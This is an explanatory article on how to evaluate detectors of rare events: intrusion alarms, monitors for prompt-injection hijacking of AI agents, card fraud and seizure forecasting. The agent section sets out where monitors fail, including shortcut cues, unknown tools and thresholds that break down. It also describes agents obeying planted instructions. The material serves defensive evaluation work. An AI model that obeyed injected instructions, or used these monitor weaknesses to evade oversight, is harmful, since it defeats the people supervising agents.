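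With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of the alerts would be real. With 70% recall, 58% would still be real. But with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect recall. False alarms therefore limit an intrusion detector far more than missed intrusions do, and Axelsson concluded that evaluators should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to catch. An ordinary false-positive rate compares them with the number of harmless events, which is so large that almost any detector looks good.

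Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so the 2% case would produce about 100 false alarms a day. One security officer might manage to check them all, but Axelsson worried that the officer would quickly learn to ignore them. The evidence came from studies in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion alarms. The number of alerts people can review is a separate limit, which card-fraud teams have studied in more detail.

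Axelsson compared published detectors with this requirement and found that several had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although a few came close. In the largest evaluation, by the US defense research agency DARPA, recall dropped sharply on new kinds of attack but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that false alarms did not rise because the testers had varied the attacks but kept the background traffic the same. If so, the evaluation did not test how the detectors would handle unfamiliar harmless activity.

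### How hard negatives change precision

Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of harmless cases directly. At the same threshold, the combined detector flagged 11.8% of benign trajectories, 21.8% of failed attacks and 38.7% of hard negatives. The false-positive rate of 19.2% is an average over the test set, in which 27% of the harmless trajectories were hard negatives. Write h for that share:

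false-positive rate = (1 − h) × 0.118 + h × 0.387

| Harmless trajectories in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

Precision varies threefold only because the harmless cases differ, since the detector, threshold and attack rate are the same in every row. Replacing all the benign trajectories with hard negatives cuts precision from 0.076 to 0.039, about as much as halving the attack rate to 1% would. An evaluator can correct for a different attack rate with the formula, but correcting for a different mix of harmless cases requires the false-positive rate for each kind, and most evaluations report only the average.

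Nobody knows the value of h for real agents. A team whose agents read security bulletins would have far more hard negatives than one whose agents book flights. At h = 5%, the precision would be about 11%, which is still poor.

Whether an alert on a failed attack is a false alarm depends on the alert's purpose. If an agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it, an alert on its session is a false alarm for someone looking for hijacks, but it might be useful to a security team trying to identify attackers.

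### New tools

All the results so far come from test sets in which every tool had also appeared in training. Abbasi and colleagues define "tool coverage" as the share of tool calls in the test set that use a tool seen in training. Tool coverage falls whenever a company connects its agents to a new calendar or payment service.

To isolate the effect, the researchers hid the names of a random share of the 103 tools during testing and changed nothing else. With all the names visible, the sequence detector had an AUROC of 0.936, the combined detector 0.879 and the behavior detector 0.830. With all the names hidden, the order reversed, as the sequence detector fell to 0.674 and the combined detector to 0.787, while the behavior detector stayed at 0.830. The combined and behavior detectors already had about the same AUROC when half the calls used a tool whose name was hidden.

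The reversal came from how the sequence detector handles unknown tools. It represents each known tool by a list of numbers learned in training, and all unknown tools by one extra list. No training trajectory contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned to use the extra list. Using it at test time pushed nearly all trajectories toward "attack", and the false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At a 2% attack rate, a detector with that false-positive rate would have a precision of at most 2.7%, even if it caught every hijack.

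Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training largely fixed this. The sequence detector then scored 0.943 with every tool known and 0.794 with none, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

Thresholds also failed for other reasons. The step-embedding detector reads a tool's name as ordinary text, so it has no entry for unknown tools. Abbasi and colleagues tested it on each of five domains after training it on the other four. It still ranked well, with AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.959, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% in the main test to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three domains. In the other two, its recall fell to 34.5% and 62.0%. They also tried resetting the thresholds of the combined and sequence detectors on 200 unlabeled trajectories from the new domain, so that each would raise its usual number of alerts. Resetting a threshold this way can't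 improve a detector's ranking. The combined detector then raised fewer false alarms, but the sequence detector's recall at a 2% attack rate fell below 28%.

### A new benchmark

The worst results came from detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo runs. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of compromised ones.

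Chance-level transfer could mean that AgentDojo is too hard for these detectors. To check, Abbasi and colleagues trained the same designs on some of AgentDojo's user tasks and tested them on others. The AUROCs rose, ranging from 0.741 for the behavior detector to 0.996 for the text detector, so at least the stronger designs can learn to detect hijacking on AgentDojo.

On AgentDrift, the text detector had learned traces of the templates used to generate the data, because each kind of trajectory had its own template. The strongest sign of a harmless trajectory was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of benign training trajectories and 5% of attacked ones. AgentDojo has a different shortcut: five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of its compromised runs and in no benign run. A rule that looks for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998.

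The same phrases also appear in 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks. The rule would have an AUROC of about 0.52 for separating successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. It detects planted instructions but is almost useless for telling whether the agent obeyed them.

Such shortcuts probably raised many published scores on these two benchmarks. But the experiment doesn't show which difference between the benchmarks caused the failure, because their tools, tasks, attacks, labels and trajectory sources all differ.

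### A monitor that transfers but still raises mostly false alerts

AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC on AgentDojo of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It checks whether each action serves the user's request, which is closer to the definition of a hijack than looking for attack phrases. It can't rely on such phrases in the tools' output because it never reads that output. However, these figures may be optimistic because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo.

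At a 2% attack rate, most of the Llama version's alerts would still be false. It flagged 90.0% of compromised runs and 17.3% of benign ones, which gives a precision of 9.6%. The Claude version flagged 88.3% and 3.8%, for a precision of 32%. That estimate is based on about 15 false alarms among 392 benign runs, and its 95% interval is 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless trajectories and its precision was 5.4%, so a buyer who saw results from just one of these benchmarks would badly misjudge the monitor.

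AlignmentCheck's decision rule also makes false alarms more likely in longer sessions, because every extra step is another chance of one. AgentDrift trajectories average fewer than six steps. If false flags were independent, the Llama version's rate of 22.1% per trajectory would correspond to about 4% per step, and a harmless session of 50 steps would trigger at least one alert about 89% of the time. Real false flags are surely not independent, but evaluators should still test monitors on sessions as long as those the monitors will process in use.

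### Recommendations and limitations

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations to evaluators:

1. Report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold and AUPRC, both at stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%.
2. Describe the harmless cases behind every precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless case and the recall for each kind of attack.
3. Report tool coverage, and include a test with many new tools.
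4. Fix thresholds without using test data, show how they behave on each test set, and train detectors for unknown tools.
5. Include a simple text detector to reveal shortcuts, and check any cue that an attacker controls.
6. Whenever a detector moves to a new benchmark, also train one on that benchmark for comparison, and state how unsuccessful attacks are labeled.
7. Put released monitors through the same tests, including their own decision rules.

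The second of these may be the cheapest to adopt, since evaluators already have the counts.

The study is limited to one pair of benchmarks, used in one direction, and one of the two is synthetic. AgentDrift's domains share no tools, which is an extreme case, and a similar test within AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the behavior and combined detectors. No attacker adapted to the detectors. Only the AlignmentCheck part was a fully prospective test, with its predictions registered before the monitor ran. One prediction was that precision would stay clearly below 50% at a 2% attack rate on both benchmarks. It held for Llama but not for Claude on AgentDojo.

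Because the detectors scored only finished sessions, the results don't show how well the detectors would predict a harmful step before it happens. The lowest attack rate in the main tests, 1%, reflects the size of the test set and isn't an estimate of how often real agents are attacked. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, even the 32% precision of the Claude version on AgentDojo would fall to about 0.2%.

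### AUPRC at a stated base rate

On a test set where half the cases are attacks, ordinary AUPRC is as misleading as ordinary precision. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) shows how to recompute AUPRC for any base rate. The paper uses "calibration" to mean this adjustment of the metric, not the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

Start at the strictest threshold and loosen it step by step. Write Rₖ and Fₖ for recall and the false-positive rate at step k, and π for the base rate expected in use. Then

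AUPRC at π = sum over k of (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × πRₖ / (πRₖ + (1 − π)Fₖ)

Each term is the recall gained at that step, multiplied by the precision the detector would have there if the base rate were π. In the earlier example, two dangerous trajectories score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Recall reaches 1/2 with no false alarms, and then 1 with a false-positive rate of 1/3. At the example's base rate of 40%, the two precisions are 1 and 0.67, and the AUPRC is 0.83. At a base rate of 2%, the second precision falls to 0.058 and the AUPRC to 0.53.

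The formula gives each false alarm extra weight. On the AgentDrift test set, one false alarm counts as about 49 when the target attack rate is 2%. The alternative is to discard real attacks at random until they make up 2% of the test set, which would leave about 17 of the 831. Siblini and colleagues compared the two methods on card-fraud data and got nearly the same average result. The formula has the advantage of using every case. An earlier version of Abbasi and colleagues' study discarded attacks instead, and its 95% interval for the combined detector was 2.46 times as wide as the interval from the formula.

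Reweighting cannot add information to the test set. At a target rate of 1 in 10,000, each false alarm in the test would count as about 10,000, so a single odd trajectory could determine the result. The formula also assumes that the spread of scores within each group, attacked and harmless, will be the same in use as in the test. The results on hard negatives and new tools give reason to doubt this.

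The combined detector's AUPRC is 0.156 at a 1% attack rate, 0.232 at 2% and 0.523 at 10%. Dividing by the chance level doesn't make these figures comparable, because the AUPRC is about 16 times the chance level at 1% but only 5 times at 10%. In simulations, *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) found that neither dividing by the chance level nor subtracting it removed the effect of the base rate. The correction for the base rate has to happen at each threshold, before the area is calculated.

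### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Saito and Rehmsmeier made an influential case for precision-recall plots in 2015. In their simulation, one threshold produced 500 hits and 160 false alarms on a balanced dataset. With ten times as many negatives, it still produced 500 hits but 1,600 false alarms. The ROC curve didn't change, but precision fell from about 76% to 24%. They also simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8 but different AUPRCs, because one was much better among its highest-scoring cases.

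A real example comes from software that searches genomes for microRNA genes. On a set of 13,555 candidates from a worm genome, of which 111 were genuine, the program RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. Another program, MiRFinder, had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. A biologist with money to test only the top candidates would do better with MiRFinder.

From examples like these many researchers concluded that AUPRC is the better measure whenever events are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that conclusion. They start by writing both areas in the same form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen real event, F(t) the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and A(t) the share of all cases that would get an alert there. Then

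AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t) / A(t)

The second formula follows from the definition of precision. False alarms make up (1 − π)F(t) of all cases and alerts make up A(t), so dividing the first by the second gives the share of alerts that are false. AUPRC is one minus the average of that share. The base rate π is the same for every forecaster tested on the same data, so the two measures compare forecasters differently because AUPRC divides by A(t). Near the top of the ranking A(t) is tiny, so a false alarm there lowers AUPRC a great deal.

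Suppose 10 of 1,000 trajectories are dangerous, and a detector ranks a harmless one first and a dangerous one second. Swapping them raises the precision at that dangerous trajectory from 1/2 to 1 and adds 0.05 to the AUPRC. If the last dangerous trajectory is at rank 501, just below a harmless one, swapping those two adds 0.000004. Each swap adds 0.0001 to the AUROC, because it corrects one of the 9,900 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless trajectory.

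Correcting a higher-ranked mistake usually raises AUPRC more than correcting a lower-ranked one. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it always does, but there are exceptions. Moving the k-th real event from rank r to rank r − 1 raises the precision at that event by k / (r(r − 1)), which shrinks as r grows but also increases with k. If a ranking has nine harmless cases, then eight real events, then one harmless case and a ninth event, correcting the lower mistake raises AUPRC more. This doesn't affect their main point that AUPRC emphasizes the top of the list whether or not events are rare.

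They therefore recommend choosing the measure according to its use. AUROC suits comparisons in which nobody yet knows how serious each kind of error will be. It also suits screening in which a miss does great harm, because the important mistakes are then far down the list. AUPRC suits searches in which each false alarm is expensive, such as choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They also warn that AUPRC favors groups with more events. In one simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC made the ranking worse in the 1% group. Results on real data were mixed when the groups' base rates were similar. A company that runs both email and coding agents could face this problem if attackers mostly target the email agents.

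McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation. The claim is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats it and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier, while *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in the esophagus, agrees with McDermott and colleagues.

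The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly recommend a plot that shows the precision at each level of recall. McDermott and colleagues object to using the area under that curve as a general-purpose ranking of models. As a compromise, Richardson and colleagues propose measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 10%. This partial area separated two simulated classifiers that the full AUROC could not, and it did not change with the base rate. For hijacked agents, the cutoff would have to be much lower. At a recall of 77% and an attack rate of 2%, at least half the alerts are real only if the false-positive rate is below 1.6%, so most of an area that runs to 10% would describe thresholds with too many false alerts to be useful.

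AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hijacked session ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUPRC at a stated base rate is the average precision an analyst would see while working down the ranked list until they had found every hijack. Precision at a fixed threshold is the share of alerts at that threshold that are real.

Which detector does better can depend on the metric. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Llama has a slightly higher AUROC than the behavior detector, 0.856 against 0.830, but a lower AUPRC at a 2% attack rate, 0.089 against 0.152. When both use thresholds set to catch 80% of the attacks in training, AlignmentCheck has the higher precision, 8.3% against 5.4%. It probably gives some harmless trajectories its highest scores, which lowers AUPRC most. An analyst with time for only a few alerts a day might therefore do better with the behavior detector, while one who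 has to find most of the hijacks would do better with AlignmentCheck.

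## Card fraud: review capacity, costs and distorted probabilities

An analyst who can review only a few alerts a day needs the real ones at the top of the list. Banks have this problem with card payments. About 17 million of the 111 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, a base rate of 0.015%, or 1 in 6,500, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. For remote payments, such as online purchases, the rate was 0.068%.

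Researchers can practice on a public sample of 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. OpenML, an online repository of machine-learning data, lists 492 of the payments (0.17%) as frauds.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how a working fraud detection system screens card payments. Automatic rules first reject plainly suspicious requests. A statistical model then scores the payments that went through, and investigators phone the holders of the highest-scoring cards. If a payment was fraudulent, the bank blocks the card. In the main experiments, investigators can check 100 cards a day, while about 185,000 payments arrive daily.

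### Precision among the top k alerts

If a team can make k checks a day, the natural score is the precision among the k highest-scoring cases:

precision at k = real events among the k highest scores / k

The threshold is the score of the k-th case, so it changes from day to day while the workload stays the same. Nobody reviews false alarms further down the list, and they don't affect precision at k, though they do lower AUROC. All forecasters face the same number of frauds on a given day, so the one with the highest precision at k also has the highest recall at k.

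One phone call covers all of a card's recent payments, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measure precision by cards as well as by payments. Their best classifier had a precision of 77% when they counted payments but 37% when they counted cards, because fraudsters often use the same card several times. The same choice arises when a monitor raises five alerts in one agent session, which could be counted as five alerts or as one flagged session.

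Precision at k also has a ceiling. If investigators check 100 cards on a day with only 50 fraudulent ones, even a perfect forecaster gets 50%. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore divide precision by its highest possible value, so a forecaster that finds 40 of the 50 gets 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The ceiling would be very low for rare acts by agents. If agents run 10,000 tasks a day and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, a team that reviews 100 tasks a day can find at most one dangerous task a day on average, a precision of 1%.

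The classifiers in the study learned from two kinds of label. Investigators check some cards and label the payments on them within a day. Labels for all other payments arrive later, after a week in the main experiment. The table shows average results on 54.8 million online payments from 2014 and 2015.

| Labels used in training | Precision, payments | Precision, cards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' and delayed labels, in two models whose outputs are averaged | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
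| Investigators' labels only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| All payments of the past week, as if labels came at once | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Investigators' and delayed labels, pooled in one model | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

The classifier trained only on investigators' labels had the worst AUROC but the second-best precision. Those labels covered mostly suspicious payments, so the classifier was good at separating frauds from other suspicious payments but poor at ranking ordinary ones, which investigators would not have checked.

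Precision at k, like precision in general, rises with the base rate. The best classifier's card precision averaged 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. Evaluators should therefore compare forecasters on the same days.

### Thresholds from costs

Precision at k is calculated for a fixed number of checks. A bank that could hire more investigators also needs to know which checks are worth making.

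Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, both measured against the correct decision in the same case. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_fa, and staying silent has an expected cost of pC_miss. The alert is cheaper when

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

Suppose a check costs €4 and always saves the money if the payment is fraudulent. The average fraudulent card payment in the EBA and ECB figures was €76. A false alarm costs €4, and a miss costs €72 more than a hit, because the bank loses €76 but doesn't pay for a check. The threshold for checking a payment is therefore a fraud probability of 4 / (4 + 72), or 5.3%. At that probability, the bank makes 19 checks for each fraud it finds, and they cost €76, the same amount that finding the fraud saves.

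The threshold falls as the amount at stake rises, from 80% for a payment of €5 to 0.53% for one of €760. More generally, decisions need calibrated probabilities when costs differ from case to case, as Zadrozny and Elkan point out in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the bank counts. Customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. A bank that considered only its own losses would value the average fraud at €47 or less and set the threshold at 8.5% or higher. It would then skip some checks that are worth making for the bank and its customers together.

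Unlike the scores for Finley's tornado forecasts, net benefit takes the costs of errors as an input. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, give the formula for N cases and a cost-based threshold t:

net benefit = hits / N − t / (1 − t) × false alarms / N

Multiplying the number of false alarms by t / (1 − t), which equals C_fa / C_miss, gives the number of hits needed to offset them. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel one hit. Finley, with 28 hits and 72 false alarms, has a positive net benefit at that threshold, while the bolder forecaster, with 40 hits and 500 false alarms, does worse than someone who never raises an alert. The bolder forecaster has a higher net benefit than Finley only if a miss costs at least 36 times as much as a false alarm.

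When more payments exceed the threshold than the team can check, it should start with those that offer the largest expected savings, calculated as the probability of fraud times the amount. A 2% chance of fraud on a €1,000 payment (€20) comes before a 20% chance on a €76 payment (€15). The forecaster with the best precision at k therefore won't always save the most money. In *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues propose comparing detectors by money gained and lost.

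Dal Pozzolo and colleagues are wary of cost-based methods because assigning a high cost to missed frauds can produce many false alarms, after which investigators may ignore further alerts. C_fa could in principle include this loss of trust, but nobody knows what figure to put on it, so a fixed number of checks is often the safer starting point.

### Why discarding harmless cases inflates probabilities

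A threshold of 5.3% makes sense only if about 5.3% of the transactions given that probability are fraudulent. One common way of training classifiers on rare events distorts their probabilities, so this no longer holds.

To stop a learning algorithm from simply calling every payment genuine, developers often discard genuine payments at random until the two classes are the same size, a method called undersampling. Consider N payments that look alike, of which a share p are frauds. Undersampling keeps all pN frauds but only a share β of the (1 − p)N genuine payments. In what remains, the share of frauds is

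s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

A well-trained model will output s instead of p. Multiplying out gives sp + βs − βsp = p, and collecting the terms in p gives the correction, which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, studied on card data:

p = βs / (βs − s + 1)

The same correction is simpler in odds, where p / (1 − p) is β times s / (1 − s). To balance the public card data, a developer keeps 492 of the 284,315 genuine payments, so β is 0.00173. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced sample. Multiplying by β gives odds of 0.0156, or a probability of about 1.5%.

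The fraud rate may also be different when the model is used than it was in the original data. For a model trained on a balanced sample, β equals the odds of fraud in the original data, so the evaluator can substitute the odds expected in use. The last column uses the odds from the 2024 fraud rate for remote payments. This assumes that frauds and genuine payments each still look as they did in 2013, which is doubtful.

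| Output of the balanced model | Probability at a base rate of 0.17% | Probability at a base rate of 0.068% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.999 | 63% | 40% |

If the bank applied its 5.3% threshold to the uncorrected outputs, it would check payments with a fraud probability as low as 1 in 10,400. At €4 a check, finding one fraud among payments at that lowest probability would cost about €41,600.

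The correction does not change how payments rank by fraud probability, so AUROC, AUPRC and precision at k cannot reveal the problem. However, the ranking by expected savings does change. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for a €1,000 payment and 0.99 for a €200 payment. The expected savings are €900 and €198 with the uncorrected outputs, but €15 and €29 with the corrected probabilities, so the smaller payment ranks higher after correction.

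Developers can also avoid the problem by training on all the data. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection by using Calibrated Probabilities* (2014) reports that training on the full data set gave significantly better results than undersampling when a model's probabilities were used to minimize expected losses.

Another correction, called Platt scaling, fits a logistic regression that predicts the true outcomes from the model's outputs. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* discusses its limitations. One follows from the formula above, where the exact correction adds a constant, ln β, to the log odds of the output. Those log odds are a curved function of the output, but Platt scaling in its usual form makes the corrected log odds a straight-line function of it, so the two can't match across the whole range. Using the log odds of the output as the regression's input removes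 this mismatch.

### What balancing does to calibration

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used simulations with event rates of 30%, 10% and 1% to measure the damage from balancing the data. They also varied the training set size and the number of predictors, which made 24 scenarios, and ran each one 2,000 times. In each run they trained logistic regressions on the original data and on three balanced versions, made by discarding non-events, duplicating events, or using SMOTE, which creates synthetic events by interpolating between real ones. They tested every model on 100,000 new cases.

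Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount to add to a model's log odds to make its probabilities right on average. It should be close to 0. At an event rate of 1%, the median for models trained on the original data was between −0.05 and 0.03. The last column below shows ln β, the intercept that the correction formula predicts after balancing.

| Event rate | Median intercept after balancing | ln β |
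|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −0.85 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −2.20 |
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −4.60 |

An intercept of −4.5 means the stated odds are 90 times too high, so a patient whose true risk is 1% gets a forecast of about 48%.

Balancing also failed to improve how well the models separated events from non-events. At the 1% event rate, the median AUROC was never higher after balancing than on the original data. Discarding non-events often reduced it, which is to be expected when a training set of 2,500 shrinks to about 25 events and 25 non-events. Balancing did raise recall at the usual threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold of a model trained on the original data had much the same effect.

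Re-estimating the intercept on the original data brought it back to between −0.07 and 0.03. Duplicating events and especially SMOTE also made the probabilities too extreme, which re-estimating the intercept doesn't correct because it only adds a constant to the log odds.

The same thing happened with real data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumors, about 20% of them malignant. All the models had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80, but those trained on balanced data greatly overestimated the risk. As a result, their net benefit was negative at thresholds of 30% and above, which means that doctors using those thresholds would have done better to refer nobody for specialist surgery than to follow these models.

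These results cover only logistic regression and event rates of 1% or more. Other algorithms may benefit more from resampling. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites work in which resampling improved the apparent discrimination of some machine-learning models, though many of them then predicted too many events. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues themselves used undersampling in their fraud classifiers. Each classifier combined 100 decision trees, each trained on all the frauds and a different random selection of genuine payments, so less information was lost. They also needed only a ranking, for which undersampling is reasonable provided that nobody treats the uncorrected outputs as probabilities.

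Bulgakov and Turchin try to address the imbalance without discarding data. In their main test on rare events, a language model reads a patient's hospital notes and predicts whether the patient will have a cardiac arrest, using only notes written at least six hours beforehand. A small classifier then predicts whether the language model is right, and the system reverses the answers predicted to be wrong. Right and wrong answers are closer in number than arrests and non-arrests, which should make the classifier easier to train.

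The gain was small. Of 8,931 admissions, 205 (2.3%) involved an arrest. On the 1,787 test cases, the reversals raised precision from 3.7% to 4.4% and left recall at 42.5%, eliminating about 70 of 440 false alarms. This may overstate the gain, because the reported setting was the one that did best on the test cases. Bulgakov and Turchin estimate that acting on the alerts would cut the cost of arrests by 23%, compared with 20% without the reversals. They assume that intervention always works and costs 2% as much as an arrest. By their formula, there is no saving if intervention costs 4.4% as much as an arrest, because the cost ratio then equals the precision. The system gives only yes/no answers, so the test doesn't measure calibration.

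### Late and selective labels

Every score so far assumes that the evaluator knows which payments were fraudulent. Banks learn this slowly and incompletely. Investigators check some payments and settle those cases within a day. Cardholders dispute other payments when they eventually read their statements, and processing a dispute takes more time. After a set period, perhaps a month, the bank counts every undisputed payment as genuine.

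Late labels make recall look too high. Suppose there are 100 frauds, investigators catch 40 at once, and customers report 15 of the other 60 within a week. Recall calculated at the end of that week is 40 / 55, or 73%, when the true figure is 40%. Precision at k doesn't have this problem, because investigators have checked all k cases. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore recommend plain precision at k for day-to-day tracking, and precision at k divided by its highest possible value only for later comparisons, once the number of frauds is known.

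Late labels also worsen forecasts, and tests that ignore the delay overstate performance. Most published studies assume that all labels arrive the next day. In the table above, the classifier trained on the past week's payments had a precision of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for the one whose labels were delayed by a week.

Some frauds never get a label, because no investigator checks the payment and the cardholder doesn't notice. They stay recorded as genuine payments, so measured recall is too high however long the evaluator waits. The missing labels also distort measured calibration. If 30% of frauds never come to light, a forecaster whose 10% forecasts are exactly right will appear to overestimate, since only 7% of those payments will be recorded as frauds.

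Missing labels also favor the forecaster already in use. Suppose a new classifier flags a fraudulent payment that both the old classifier and the cardholder missed. The records list the payment as genuine, so the correct warning counts as a false alarm. Testing a new monitor on old agent logs risks the same mistake if people reviewed only the old monitor's alerts.

Using only the checked payments doesn't help, because they are very different from the rest. With the best classifier, about three-quarters of the alerts were frauds, compared with 0.24% of all payments. A standard remedy is importance weighting, which weights each checked case in inverse proportion to its chance of being checked. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried it in training, precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68 on the 2014–2015 data and from 0.73 to 0.59 on data from 2013. They think it failed because the payments most likely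 to be checked were also the most likely to be frauds, so the method gave less weight to the most useful examples. The weighting worked when they instead drew the labeled payments at random from those above €500.

Weighting cannot recover cases that had no chance of being checked. The bank would have to check some unflagged payments at random to estimate how many frauds it misses. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider such checks unrealistic, since investigators would ignore the requests and every random check would leave a riskier payment unexamined. That is a real drawback, but without random checks the bank learns of missed frauds only from customers' complaints.

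Acting on an alert also changes the data, because blocking a card prevents later frauds on it. Historical data contain long runs of fraud on cards that nobody blocked in time, so a classifier that has the card number as an input can get easy hits by matching transactions to cards with earlier frauds. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed the card number from the inputs for this reason.

### Fraudsters who adapt

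Fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working, and customers' spending habits change too. A score from past data therefore tends to overstate how well a detector will do next month. To measure the effect of a sudden change, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues built ten test streams, each joining payments from two non-consecutive months. After the join, card precision fell by 12.5% for a classifier that used only delayed labels and by 7.7% for one that also used investigators' recent labels.

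Splitting old data at random into training and test sets hides this decline, because the classifier trains on payments from the same days as the test payments, and possibly on frauds from the same campaigns. Training on earlier payments and testing on later ones avoids this problem. It still can't show how fraudsters will respond to the new detector, because the frauds in the test were committed while the old one was in use.

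New fraud methods can also corrupt the labels. Fraudsters increasingly persuade people to send the money themselves. The EBA and ECB report that such cases rose from 55% of fraudulent credit transfers by number in 2023 to 71% in 2024, although they remain a small share of card fraud. An investigator who calls a victim during such a scam may hear that the payment is genuine and record a correct alert as a false alarm.

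## Epileptic seizures: warnings in time and the chance baseline

A fraud forecaster gives each card payment one score, and each payment is either fraudulent or genuine. A seizure can start at any second of the day, so the data isn't already divided into cases to score. Before calculating recall or precision, researchers have to decide how soon after a warning a seizure must come for the warning to count as correct, how long the warning lasts and what counts as one seizure. Anyone scoring forecasts for an agent that runs for days without a break has to make the same kinds of decisions.

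Almost 1% of people have epilepsy, and drugs fail to control the seizures of about 30% of them, according to *Seizure prediction*, a 2018 review by Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues. Most patients spend less than 0.1% of their time having seizures, according to a 2016 commentary in the journal *Brain*, also titled *Seizure prediction*. Much of the burden comes from not knowing when the next seizure will start. Researchers look for warning signs in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull.

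### How long a warning lasts

A warning that a seizure will come eventually is nearly always right but useless. In *The seizure prediction characteristic*, Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003) therefore attach two periods to every alarm. The first, the prediction horizon, is the time needed to react, and a seizure that starts within it counts as missed. The second is the occurrence period, and the alarm is correct only if a seizure starts during it. With a horizon of 5 minutes and an occurrence period of 30 minutes, an alarm at noon is correct if a seizure starts between 12:05 and 12:35.

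The right lengths for the warning time and the occurrence period depend on what the warning is for. An implanted stimulator may need only a few seconds to act, while a swimmer needs time to get out of the pool. A longer occurrence period makes an alarm more likely to be right but also keeps the patient anxious or drugged for longer. For an agent, the window could be measured in steps instead of minutes.

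False alarms also need a different measure, because the usual false-positive rate depends on the number of correct rejections, and a night without seizures has no definite number of them. Researchers instead count false alarms per hour or per day, but the result depends on which hours are included. If a device raises 12 false alarms in 24 hours and stays silent for an hour after each, the rate is 0.5 per hour of recording, but 1 per hour in which the device could have raised an alarm. *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning* excludes the silent hours.

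Precision still depends on the base rate, here the number of seizures per hour. Winterhalder and colleagues put the average for patients with drug-resistant focal epilepsy at about three seizures a month. A forecaster that predicted all three but raised 0.15 false alarms an hour would produce 108 false alarms a month, so 97% of its alarms would be false. In hospital, where doctors reduce the medication to record seizures before surgery, patients can average 0.15 seizures an hour, and at that rate half of the same forecaster's alarms would be false.

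### Scoring seconds or scoring seizures

Many systems that read EEGs only detect seizures that are already under way or in a finished recording. This differs from forecasting because the evidence of the seizure is already in the signal. But detection researchers have the most carefully worked-out rules for counting events, which forecasters also need.

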